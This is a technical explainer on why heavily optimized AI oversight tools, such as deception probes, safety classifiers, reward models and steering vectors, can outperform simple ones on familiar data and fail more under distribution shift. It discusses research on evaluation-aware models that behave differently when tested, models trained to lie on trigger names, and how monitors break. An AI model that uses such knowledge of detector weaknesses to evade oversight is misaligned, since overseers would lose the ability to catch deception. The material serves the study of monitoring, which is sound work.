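# Why heavily optimized oversight tools can beat simple ones on familiar data and fail more on new data

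## The tools, the ways of fitting them, and what "brittle" means

Developers oversee large language models partly with automatic tools. An oversight tool is any instrument that scores or changes an AI system's behaviour for safety purposes. For example, it may flag a request for help with a cyberattack or alter the model's computation to suppress a habit.

Developers make nearly all of these tools by fitting, which means collecting labelled examples and setting the tool's numbers so that its output agrees with the labels. They can fit lightly, by averaging each class of examples and subtracting one average from the other, or heavily, by training a small neural network a hundred times and keeping the best result. The heavily fitted tool usually scores higher on unseen examples from the same source as the training data. On examples from other sources, its lead can shrink or it can score lower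 than the simple tool, and people then call it brittle.

Machine learning researchers usually expect models that do better on familiar test data to do better on new data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this mostly held across a wide range of image models. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several datasets with the opposite correlation, where optimizing for the familiar score eventually reduced performance on new data. Since both patterns occur, the question for oversight tools is when to expect each one.

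### Four kinds of tool

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception or harmful intent, from these activations. Google uses probes in its public Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes. Gemini computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation.

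A text classifier works on the words themselves. To train one that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic wrote plain-language rules on what its model Claude may and may not help with, then generated synthetic training examples from those rules. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later version takes the request and the reply together as input, because a reply about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the request that set up the phrase as code for chemical reagents.

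A reward model scores responses, and developers use the score as the objective in further training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to train one. For each prompt, a person or an automatic judge compares two responses and marks one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The developer then adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score higher. For example, if a prompt ends with "Answer without the letter u", a good reward model should prefer the response that obeys. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, identifies this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. Many probes are also fitted by logistic regression.

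A steering direction is a vector that a developer adds to a model's activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour rather than score it. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to put type hints, a kind of annotation, into its Python code more often in evaluations than in deployment. Adding a vector that suppressed the model's awareness of evaluation made it write code in tests as it would in deployment. They had built the vector from the original model, before the extra training, so it had to work on a model it did not come from.

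### Scoring with a direction

The simplest probes, called linear probes, and the steering directions are both lists of numbers as long as the activation. A linear probe scores an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the activation and adding up the products, which is called the dot product. With the direction (2, −1, 0) and the activation (3, 1, 5), the score is 6 − 1 + 0 = 5. Real activations have thousands of entries. Each token has its own activation, so a developer has to combine many scores into one, for instance by averaging them over the response.

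The standard measure of such a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two deceptive responses score 5 and 2, and two honest ones score 3 and 1. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, prefer AUROC to accuracy because it needs no threshold, and probes with different scales don't share one. But if new data raise every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change, while an alarm whose threshold was chosen on the old data goes off far too often.

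### Three probes from one labelled set

Suppose a developer wants a probe for deception. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes the standard training data as instruction pairs, in which the same statement is produced once under an honest instruction and once under a deceptive one. Bajwa and Poesio made their pairs from 306 true facts. In one half of each pair, the system prompt (the standing instruction at the top of a conversation) tells the model that it is an honest assistant, and in the other half that it is a deceptive one. The reply in both halves is the same fact without its last five words, so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. They took activations only from the reply, because the instruction contains the label.

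The difference-in-means direction runs from the average activation over the honest halves of the pairs to the average over the deceptive halves. Computing it takes only these two averages and a subtraction, which cancels whatever the two halves of a pair share. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call the result a mass-mean probe and describe it as "optimization-free".

The Fisher direction, used in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), needs one more statistic, the within-class covariance. This is a table of how much each entry of the activation varies among responses with the same label, and which entries vary together. Multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of this table gives less weight to directions in which responses vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. Marks and Tegmark consider a model that represents truth along one direction and another feature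 along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. The other feature then affects the truth score, and the covariance correction tilts the probe to cancel that effect. They recommend the correction for data from the same source as the training set, where the covariance is known.

Difference-in-means and Fisher directions are both moment-based estimators, which means they can be calculated in closed form from simple averages. An algorithm fits a logistic regression probe by changing the weights step by step to reduce classification loss, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and labels. Examples near the boundary between the classes affect the result most. If a flat boundary can separate the training classes completely and nothing restrains the weights, the algorithm moves toward the boundary with the widest empty margin on either side. A few examples at the edge of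 that margin then determine the boundary's position.

Most developers limit the weights by penalizing their size. This is a form of regularization, the general term for methods that make a tool follow its training data less closely. Bajwa and Poesio set the penalty at 10, while Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) set theirs at 0.001 in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The two settings may not be on the same scale, but "logistic regression" can clearly mean quite different amounts of fitting in two papers.

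On familiar data, the choice among difference in means, LDA and logistic regression often matters little. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compares them using 400 training examples and activations with 2,048 to 2,560 entries. On held-out data, LDA stayed close to logistic regression, and its median lead over difference in means was 0.008 AUROC, with a lead of 0.002 in the easy cases and 0.117 in the hard ones. LDA, which computes the Fisher direction in closed form, behaved like the fitted probe here, so closed-form methods do not always belong with the simple tools.

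### Four meanings of "more optimized"

The difference in means, the Fisher direction and logistic regression use progressively more statistics from the same examples. The probe stays the same size, because all three directions have one number per entry of the activation.

A developer can also give a tool more adjustable parameters. Kramár and colleagues moved from linear probes to small neural networks with attention heads, components that learn which tokens of a prompt to weight most. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie-detecting probes with 1,200 to 30,000 parameters.

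A tool can also be trained more, either on more examples or with more passes over them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes trained on as many as 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether they contain knowing falsehoods. Kramár and colleagues ran 1,000 passes over their data and report little or no overfitting on their validation sets.

Choosing the best of many candidates is also a form of fitting, even when each candidate's training was ordinary, because the winner's score partly reflects luck on the data used to choose it. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They also used AlphaEvolve, an automated search program, to propose designs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on 2,000 deception probes. Choosing a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032 over the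 baseline. Choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but this is an upper bound because the choice used the test results.

These four can affect transfer in different directions. The best evidence for treating them separately comes from Goyal and colleagues, who varied two of them independently. They trained probes on one type of lie and tested them on others. For probes with access to the audited model's hidden layers, more training data lowered AUROC on the new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average, while making the probe 25 times larger raised it by 0.030. The effects are small, but they would roughly cancel if both changes were grouped as "more optimized". Kramár and colleagues' results also differ by type of optimization, though more elaborate fitting helped even on test sets that all differed from the training data. Choosing among starting points cut the weighted error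 by 0.008 on average, while moving from the plain linear probe to the best architecture cut it by 0.039.

### Three claims about new data

In-distribution performance is performance on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Transfer performance, which many papers call out-of-distribution performance, is performance on data from a different source, without refitting. The two can differ widely. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that a logistic regression probe for detecting malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.997 on held-out examples from the training datasets and 0.912 on datasets kept out of training. With the most data and full access, Goyal and colleagues' lie probes averaged 0.99 on the familiar type of lie and 0.67 on new ones.

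Neither drop is evidence about fitting yet, because a simpler tool's score might have fallen as far. Sometimes the test has also changed. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the older RewardBench. Most of the newer prompts are unseen, but the newer test also offers four responses instead of two, so blind guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

To blame a tool's failure on how it was fitted, we have to compare it with other tools or compare different strengths of fitting. People use "brittle" for three different results of such a comparison. The scores below are invented.

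| Claim | Tool | In-distribution AUROC | Transfer AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider gap | Simple | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| | Fitted | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Reversal | Simple | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| | Fitted | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Transfer falls as fitting increases | Simple | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| | Fitted to 100 examples | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| | Fitted to 1,000 examples | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
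| | Fitted to 10,000 examples | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

With a wider gap, the fitted tool's score falls more than the simple tool's on new data but stays higher. A developer should deploy the fitted tool but distrust its advertised score. Part of the gap can come from the fitted tool's higher starting score. If a shift takes both tools down to chance, the one that started at 0.98 loses 0.48 and the one that started at 0.90 loses 0.40, whatever the reason for the failure.

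In a reversal, the optimized tool beats the simple one on familiar data but does worse on new data. The optimized tool therefore always has a wider gap between its familiar-data and new-data performance, but a reversal also makes the simple tool the one to deploy. Claiming a reversal requires the most evidence, and a study that reports only how much each tool's performance drops has not established one.

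The claim that transfer falls as fitting increases compares weaker and stronger fitting of the same tool. In the invented example, the simple tool is the worst of the four on new data, so there is no reversal, but the developer still made transfer worse by going past 100 examples. Later sections state which claim each study supports.

### Why oversight depends on transfer

Oversight tools seldom run on data that closely matches their training data. Even for misuse, where experts can write realistic attack prompts, the training set is incomplete. Kramár and colleagues trained mostly on short prompts, because including very long ones multiplied the cost of training by 22. Their averaging linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. A probe with attention heads missed 88% of the long attacks after training on short prompts, but only 1% when the training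 data included long prompts. Narrow training data caused this failure, not strong fitting, and the simplest probe failed most often.

The gap is harder to close for deception. Researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to get some result. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as models told to lie, models playing a dishonest character, or models trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. A model of the last kind may be acting on reflex, much as an opossum plays dead, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector could identify that reflex perfectly and still be useless for detecting strategic deception.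 Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether detectors trained on simple cases will fail on strategic ones, but they do not predict that the detectors will fail.

Mallen and colleagues split the problem into two shifts that can be reproduced in an experiment. People can label only the questions they can answer, so a probe must generalize from easy questions to hard ones. People can also trust a model's answers only where they can verify them, so the probe must generalize from cases where the model tells the truth to cases where it does not. To reproduce both shifts, the researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt, fitted probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice", and tested the probes on hard questions that mentioned "Bob".

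Collecting more substitute data does not make it realistic. The FIBS dataset combines 28 families of transcripts, including deception games, instructions and pressure to lie, and conversations in which the assistant has already behaved disreputably. Its makers describe all but one of the families as relatively simple evaluations or settings unrealistic for the deployment of a frontier model.

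## Why a fitted direction wins, and when a shift reverses the order

Even with unlimited training data and perfect labels, a fitted probe can beat the difference in means on familiar data and lose to it on new data. A calculation with two classes shows how this happens, and when the difference in means fails instead.

### The ratio that sets a probe's AUROC

Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve. The difference in means, d, is the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one. Both classes scatter around their averages in the same way, described by the within-class covariance S. Suppose also that the developer knows d and S exactly. In practice, developers have to estimate them from limited examples, which adds errors that the next section covers.

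A probe with weights w turns each activation into one score. Deceptive responses outscore honest ones by w·d on average. Within a class, the scores have variance w·Sw, where Sw is the covariance table multiplied by the weights. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the gap by the standard deviation:

ratio = w·d / √(w·Sw)

Now draw one deceptive and one honest response at random, and subtract the honest score from the deceptive one. The result is also Gaussian. Its average is w·d and its variance is 2w·Sw, because each of the two scores adds its own scatter. AUROC is the probability that this result is above zero, so

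AUROC = Φ(ratio / √2)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A ratio of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, a ratio of 1 gives 0.760, and a ratio of 3 gives 0.983. Multiplying all the weights by ten changes nothing, so only the probe's direction matters.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) tested this textbook formula on probes for three language models. The measured AUROCs were close to the predicted curve, even though the formula has no adjustable constants. Most of the score distributions within each class were roughly bell-shaped.

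The best direction is easier to find after a change of coordinates called whitening, which stretches and rotates the activation space until the scatter within each class is equally wide in every direction. All probes of the same length then have the same noise in their scores, so the best one points along the gap between the two class averages. In the original coordinates, that probe is S⁻¹d, the Fisher direction, and its ratio is √(d·S⁻¹d). Marks and Tegmark explain their covariance correction in the same way. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC on classes like these.

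Marks and Tegmark also prove that logistic regression finds the Fisher direction if it has unlimited data of this kind. The results below therefore apply to fitted linear probes generally, though a probe trained on few examples with a weak penalty can learn a different direction.

The difference in means is already the Fisher direction if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Luthra, Bryant and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?*, showing that on whitened features, the linear probe with the lowest squared error points along the line between the class averages. A developer who whitens the activations and then subtracts one class average from the other has therefore built an LDA probe. Without whitening, the two directions differ. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) describes the covariance of activation vectors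 with about 4,000 entries as far from equal across directions, and reports a mean AUROC of 0.834 for the plain difference in means and 0.920 for a regularized LDA.

### Subtracting noise that two features share

In an invented example, an activation has two entries, a signal feature and a helper feature. The signal feature is higher when a model is deceptive, but it also varies with something irrelevant, such as how formal the writing is. The helper feature mostly follows formality, and its average is the same in honest and deceptive responses. Within each class, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The difference in means between the classes is d = (1, 0).

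The difference-in-means probe does not use the helper feature. The probe's gap is 1 and its noise has variance 1, so the ratio is 1 and the AUROC is 0.760.

The Fisher direction is proportional to (1, −0.9), so the probe takes the signal feature and subtracts 0.9 times the helper feature. A very formal response has high values on both, and the subtraction removes most of formality's effect on the score. The gap between the classes is still 1, because the helper feature has the same average in both, but the variance of the score falls from 1 to 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. The ratio of the gap to the standard deviation rises to 1/√0.19, or 2.29, and the AUROC rises to 0.948.

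The helper feature can't detect deception on its own. It helps only because its noise is correlated with the noise in the signal feature. The probe still subtracts 0.9 times the helper feature on new data, so if that correlation weakens enough, the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it. With a new correlation r, the variance of the Fisher score is 1.81 − 1.8r.

| Correlation on the new data | Difference in means | Fisher direction |
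|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.760 | 0.987 |
| 0.9, as in training | 0.760 | 0.948 |
| 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.796 |
| 0.45 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 0 | 0.760 | 0.700 |
| −0.9 | 0.760 | 0.649 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the Fisher probe has lost 0.152 and the simple probe has lost nothing, but the Fisher probe is still the better detector. Below 0.45, the simple probe is better. A shift can also help the Fisher probe, as the row for 0.95 shows. In every row, each feature has the same average and variance within each class as it had in training, so a developer who compared old and new data one feature at a time would find no difference.

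If the correlation is c in training and r on the new data, the Fisher weights are (1, −c) and the Fisher score has variance 1 + c² − 2cr on the new data. The difference-in-means score has variance 1. Both probes have the same gap, so the Fisher probe does better only when c² − 2cr is negative. For positive c, this means the correlation on the new data must be more than half its training value (r > c/2).

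Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse the same set-up without fixing the variances at 1. If the signal feature has standard deviation s₁ and the helper s₂, the optimal weight on the helper is −c·s₁/s₂ per unit of weight on the signal. Here c·s₁/s₂ is the slope, which is how much the signal feature's noise rises, on average, when the helper feature rises by one unit. The rule above holds for this slope instead of the correlation. The Fisher probe can therefore lose its whole lead while the correlation stays at 0.9, if the helper's standard deviation doubles and the signal's stays the same. If all the noise grows in proportion, both probes get worse and the Fisher probe stays ahead.

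Because s₂ is in the denominator, a helper feature that hardly varies can get a very large weight. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the general point that a linear model can give an arbitrarily high weight to a feature with no statistical association with the label. If the helper's standard deviation is 0.1 in training, its weight is −9, and a standard deviation of 0.2 on new data is enough to eliminate the lead.

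The example is simpler than real activations in two ways. First, the difference in means stays at 0.760 only because it puts no weight on the helper. Real activations have thousands of entries, and the difference in means puts some weight on nearly all of them, so a change in covariance alters its noise too. Second, the Fisher direction for real activations makes many subtractions at once, and a shift may disrupt some and leave others working. Regularization weakens these subtractions, which moves a probe part of the way from the Fisher direction back to the difference in means.

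### When the averages mislead

So far we have assumed that the difference in means d stays the same. In that case w·d is positive for both probe directions, so under this model neither probe can fall below chance, however much the covariance changes. An AUROC clearly below 0.5 is therefore a sign that d has changed.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. For one dataset, they told a model to pretend to be dishonest and counted its true statements as lies, since the user expected false ones. A logistic regression probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. The failure came from the reversed training labels, not from how hard the probe was fitted.

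A shift in the averages can also hurt the simple tool more than the fitted one. In a second invented activation, the genuine feature responds to deception and has variance 1. The incidental feature, perhaps one that follows response length, differs between the classes only because of how someone collected the training set. It has variance 9 and is independent of the genuine feature. The class averages differ by 1 on each feature, so d = (1, 1).

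The difference in means weights the two features equally. Its gap is 2, its noise has variance 10, and its AUROC is 0.673. The Fisher direction divides each feature's gap by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 1/9 and an AUROC of 0.772. If deceptive and honest responses have the same average length in new data, the incidental gap vanishes. The Fisher probe's AUROC then drops to 0.749 and that of the difference in means drops to 0.588, so the simple tool starts lower and also loses more. If the incidental gap instead changes sign, the difference in means drops to exactly 0.5, while the Fisher probe still has an AUROC of 0.72.

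Here a developer could get the Fisher probe's protection without estimating any correlations. Dividing each feature by its within-class standard deviation before taking the averages gives exactly the same probe, because the two features are independent. In the formality example this step changes nothing because both features already have variance 1 and all the useful information is in their correlation.

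The Fisher direction has an advantage because the incidental feature is noisy. If that feature's variance were 1/9 instead, the Fisher weights would be 1 and 9, and most of the score would come from the feature that will stop working.

| Variance of the incidental feature | Direction | AUROC in training | AUROC after its gap vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Difference in means | 0.673 | 0.588 |
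| 9 | Fisher | 0.772 | 0.749 |
| 1 | Both (they coincide) | 0.841 | 0.691 |
| 1/9 | Difference in means | 0.910 | 0.749 |
| 1/9 | Fisher | 0.987 | 0.588 |

With the quiet incidental feature, the order reverses by a wide margin. One such feature would be a fixed phrase that appears in every deceptive training example and in no honest one, which gives a clear gap between the two groups and almost no noise.

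Both tools depend on the averages. The difference in means is more vulnerable to a confound when the confounding feature is noisy, because it doesn't adjust for noise, while the Fisher direction is more vulnerable when that feature has little noise. Unlike the difference in means, the Fisher direction is also vulnerable to changes in covariance, which can undo its corrections even when every average stays the same.

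Training on pairs removes only some of this risk. Subtracting one half of a pair from the other cancels topic and length, but the instruction to be honest or deceptive still differs between the halves and can itself leave a gap. Pairing also doesn't ensure that the noise in a new data source will have the same structure as the noise in the old one.

### Where a concept varies and where to read it

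In the formality example, deception moves the activation along (1, 0), but the best probe points along (1, −0.9), 42 degrees away. This is odd if we expect a good deception probe to point in the direction that represents deception.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use recordings of brain activity to explain the mismatch. If one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat, subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly. The weights are 1 and −1, equal in size, although the second electrode picks up no brain signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

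Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the strengths with which the signal appears in each channel a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern itself would be the best filter if only amplification mattered, but to suppress noise, the filter should be as close to perpendicular as possible to the strongest sources of noise. In the formality example, the noise is strongest along (1, 1). The Fisher direction is 87 degrees from (1, 1) because it is rotated away from the concept direction.

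This can happen without a confound. In one of their examples, two classes differ only in channel 1, by 3 units, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. LDA gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. The correlation between score and label is 0.83 with channel 1 alone and 0.92 with the LDA weights. Similarly, the tilted truth probe of Marks and Tegmark detects truth better than the plain difference in means on the training data, but it is a worse estimate of where the model represents truth. In their experiments, Marks and Tegmark use the plain difference in means on every dataset except the one they trained on.

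Multiplying the covariance of the data by a single probe's weights turns the filter back into a pattern, up to a scale factor. In the formality example, multiplying S by (1, −0.9) gives (0.19, 0), which points along d. Sadeghi and Becker show that, in general, the Fisher direction's pattern is the difference in means. The two probes are therefore the filter and the pattern for the same separation between the classes.

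Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained linear probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead it to the right answer if copied into a run without reasoning. To push the model toward right answers, they built directions from the class averages rather than the probes' weights, because a linear classifier's weights also cancel noise and generally do not point along the difference between the classes.

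Someone who inspects a fitted probe's weights to find which parts of an activation represent deception can thus make the surgeon's mistake. Steering with the weights carries a related risk. Adding (1, −0.9) to an activation raises the signal feature but also lowers the helper feature by 0.9, even though honest and deceptive responses don't differ on the helper feature.

### Predicting transfer from agreement between scores

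The same reasoning undermines the usual way of comparing probes, which is to take the cosine between their weight vectors as a measure of whether they detect the same thing. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, yet they can rank responses almost identically. If the two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01, respectively, the correlation between the probes' scores is 0.995, because the large weights multiply a feature that barely varies.

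Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting the comparison with Σ, the covariance of the test data with both classes together:

similarity(u, v) = u·Σv / (√(u·Σu) × √(v·Σv))

The measure is the correlation between the scores of probe u and probe v on the test data, which is the covariance of the scores divided by the product of their standard deviations.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, this similarity predicted how well a truth probe fitted on one dataset would work on another. A linear fit explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations had 8,192 entries but varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, so the ordinary cosine gave thousands of nearly constant directions the same weight as the few that affect the scores.

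Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the test to 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks, using three models and several layers. They trained a logistic regression probe on each dataset. To test whether similarity between probes predicts how well an old probe does on a new dataset, they compared the old probe with one trained on half of the new data, then computed the old probe's AUROC on the other half. The similarity measure predicted AUROC with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, while the R² for ordinary cosine similarity ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

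They also derived the relationship between the old probe's AUROC on the new data and its similarity to the best possible probe. Let s be the old probe's signal-to-noise ratio on the new data. When the best possible probe separates the new classes very well, the old probe's similarity to it is close to s/√(4 + s²), while the old probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2). Both curves are steep in the middle and flatten toward the ends, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. A similarity of 0 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5, and a similarity of 0.5 to about 0.79.

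Correlations between entries were essential. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte kept each entry's variance but set all the correlations to zero, R² on the general language tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002. This agrees with the formality example, in which checking features one at a time misses the change that matters. The result does not show that changes in correlations cause most transfer failures, because a change in the averages also changes which probe is best for the new data, and the similarity score combines both effects.

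With difference-in-means probes, the law's R² fell to 0.79. The derivation works for any old probe, but it requires the new-data probe used for comparison to be close to the Fisher direction, and a difference in means usually isn't. The lower R² means the prediction is less reliable with these probes, but it doesn't show whether the probes themselves transfer worse. In the formality example with the correlation gone, the best probe for the new data is the difference in means, so the old difference-in-means probe has a similarity of 1 with it, while the old Fisher probe has a similarity of 0.78.

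The measure is of limited use for forecasting because computing it requires labelled examples from the new source, and a developer who has those can measure the old probe's AUROC directly.

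## Small samples, shortcuts and selection

So far we have assumed that the developer knows the difference in means d and the within-class covariance S exactly. Real developers estimate both from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, then pick one probe from many candidates. Each of these steps can make a heavily fitted probe worse, even if the correlations between features stay the same.

### Estimating a covariance from too few examples

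An activation with 4,000 entries has 4,000 averages per class, but its covariance table holds about 8 million distinct numbers. With 400 examples, the estimated table has zero variance in about 3,600 directions, because 400 points can't spread out in more than 400. The Fisher direction divides by the variance in each direction, so it is undefined here unless the table is adjusted. With a few more examples than entries, it is defined, but the estimated variance in some directions is far too small. Dividing by a variance that is 100 times too small multiplies any error in the estimated averages along that direction by 100.

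In *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, Bickel and Levina (2004) worked out how bad this can get by comparing Fisher's rule with the independence rule, which ignores all correlations and divides each feature's difference in means by that feature's variance. If every feature has the same variance, the independence rule is the difference in means.

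Bickel and Levina's theorem covers two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. The variance in every direction lies between two fixed positive bounds, the class averages are close to zero on most features, and the classes are at least a distance c apart after whitening. They let the number of features p and the number of examples n grow, and looked for the highest error rate on any problem of this kind.

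If p/n grows without limit, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule tends to 50%, no better than guessing. When the covariance has no inverse, Bickel and Levina invert it only in the directions in which the training data vary. If (log p)/n shrinks to zero, a much weaker condition on the data, the worst-case error of the independence rule tends to Φ(−c√K/(1 + K)). Here K is the largest possible ratio between the highest and lowest noise variance in any direction, after each feature is scaled to variance 1. The best achievable error is Φ(−c/2), which the independence rule reaches when K = 1. If the best achievable error is 1%, the formula gives about 4% for K = 5 and 21% for K = 30. Bickel and Levina put K at roughly 30 for a leukaemia gene dataset on which the independence rule did much better than Fisher's.

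The proof for Fisher's rule assumes that the noise is equal in all directions. The few directions in which the training data vary are then random and contain, on average, only a fraction n/p of the squared length of d. With n = 400 examples and p = 4,000 entries, Fisher's rule discards an average of nine tenths of that squared length.

Activations don't fit these conditions well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that they can vary along far fewer dimensions than they have entries, so their variances are far from equal. This leaves Fisher's rule with fewer directions that matter, but it also makes K large, which weakens the guarantee for the independence rule. Bickel and Levina note that if all features share the same positive correlation, the independence rule's worst case is also no better than guessing. Fan and Fan show that the rule can also do no better than guessing when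 it uses every feature, because the small errors in thousands of estimated averages add up. But worst cases don't always occur. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, LDA did slightly better than the difference in means with far fewer examples than entries.

*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) gives formulas for the average case rather than the worst case, when the numbers of features (p) and examples (n) are both large and n is greater than p. If the noise is equal in all directions, there is nothing to correct, and estimating the covariance anyway multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by √(1 − p/n). The table applies these formulas to 1,000 features and a best possible AUROC of 0.98.

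| Training examples | Difference in means | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 1,111 | 0.96 | 0.71 |

Because these scores are on familiar data, estimation error can't explain a reversal by itself. A probe that suffers from it badly would already be behind before the shift. But estimation error can leave a flaw that barely lowers the score on a familiar test set. For example, a feature with a gap of 1 between the classes and a variance of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.760. If the fitted probe also puts a stray weight of 1 on a direction with variance 0.01, the AUROC on familiar data is 0.759. If the variance in that direction rises to 1 in a new source, the AUROC falls to 0.691.

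### How a maximum-margin probe comes to use a shortcut

*Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out that a flat boundary can almost always separate the training classes perfectly when there are far more features than examples. Many boundaries then do equally well on the training data, and the fitting procedure determines which one the developer gets.

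Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when logistic regression without a penalty can put every training example on the correct side, plain gradient descent moves the weights toward the direction of the maximum-margin solution. This is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1, where a positive score means the example is on the correct side. Once every example is on the correct side, longer weights always reduce the loss further, so the weights grow forever. The loss on an example shrinks exponentially with its score, so eventually nearly all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the lowest scores, and only they still affect the direction. Convergence is very slow, with an error that shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Other algorithms, such as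 Adam, can converge to a different direction.

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the label in the training data but has nothing to do with it. Any classifier would use a shortcut if it were the only good feature. It isn't obvious why classifiers also rely on shortcuts when a genuine feature separates the classes perfectly. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) explains this for linear classifiers.

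In images of digits, the more training examples there are, the longer the weights have to be to give all of them a score of at least 1. A suspected but unproven reason is that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. If a shortcut agrees with the label in most examples and disagrees in a few, a classifier that uses only genuine features still needs weights long enough for the whole training set. A classifier that also puts some weight on the shortcut can fit the majority with little added length, so its weights on the genuine features only have to be long enough for the small minority. Its weights are shorter overall, so the maximum-margin rule picks it.

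An invented example shows the trade-off. A genuine feature always has the correct sign, while a shortcut, perhaps a stock phrase, has a value of +1 where it agrees with the label and −1 where it disagrees. The shortcut agrees in many examples, and the hardest of these has a genuine value of only 0.2. It disagrees in a few, and the hardest of these has a genuine value of 1. For every example to score at least 1, the genuine feature alone needs a weight of 5. With the shortcut, weights of 1.67 and 0.67 are enough, since 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1 and 1.67 − 0.67 = 1, and the weight vector's length falls from 5 to about 1.8. If the shortcut disagrees with the label everywhere in new data, the probe misclassifies every response with a genuine value below 0.4, though the genuine feature alone would classify them all correctly.

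Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, for any task of this type, the shortcut's weight lies between 1 − 2√q and 1/q − 1, where q is the length of the weights needed for the minority divided by the length needed for all examples. As the minority shrinks, q goes to zero and the shortcut's weight rises to about 1. Reversing the shortcut lowers an example's score by twice the shortcut's weight, so any weight above 0.5 misclassifies the examples that scored exactly 1. When the two groups are equally hard, q is 1 and the shortcut gets no weight.

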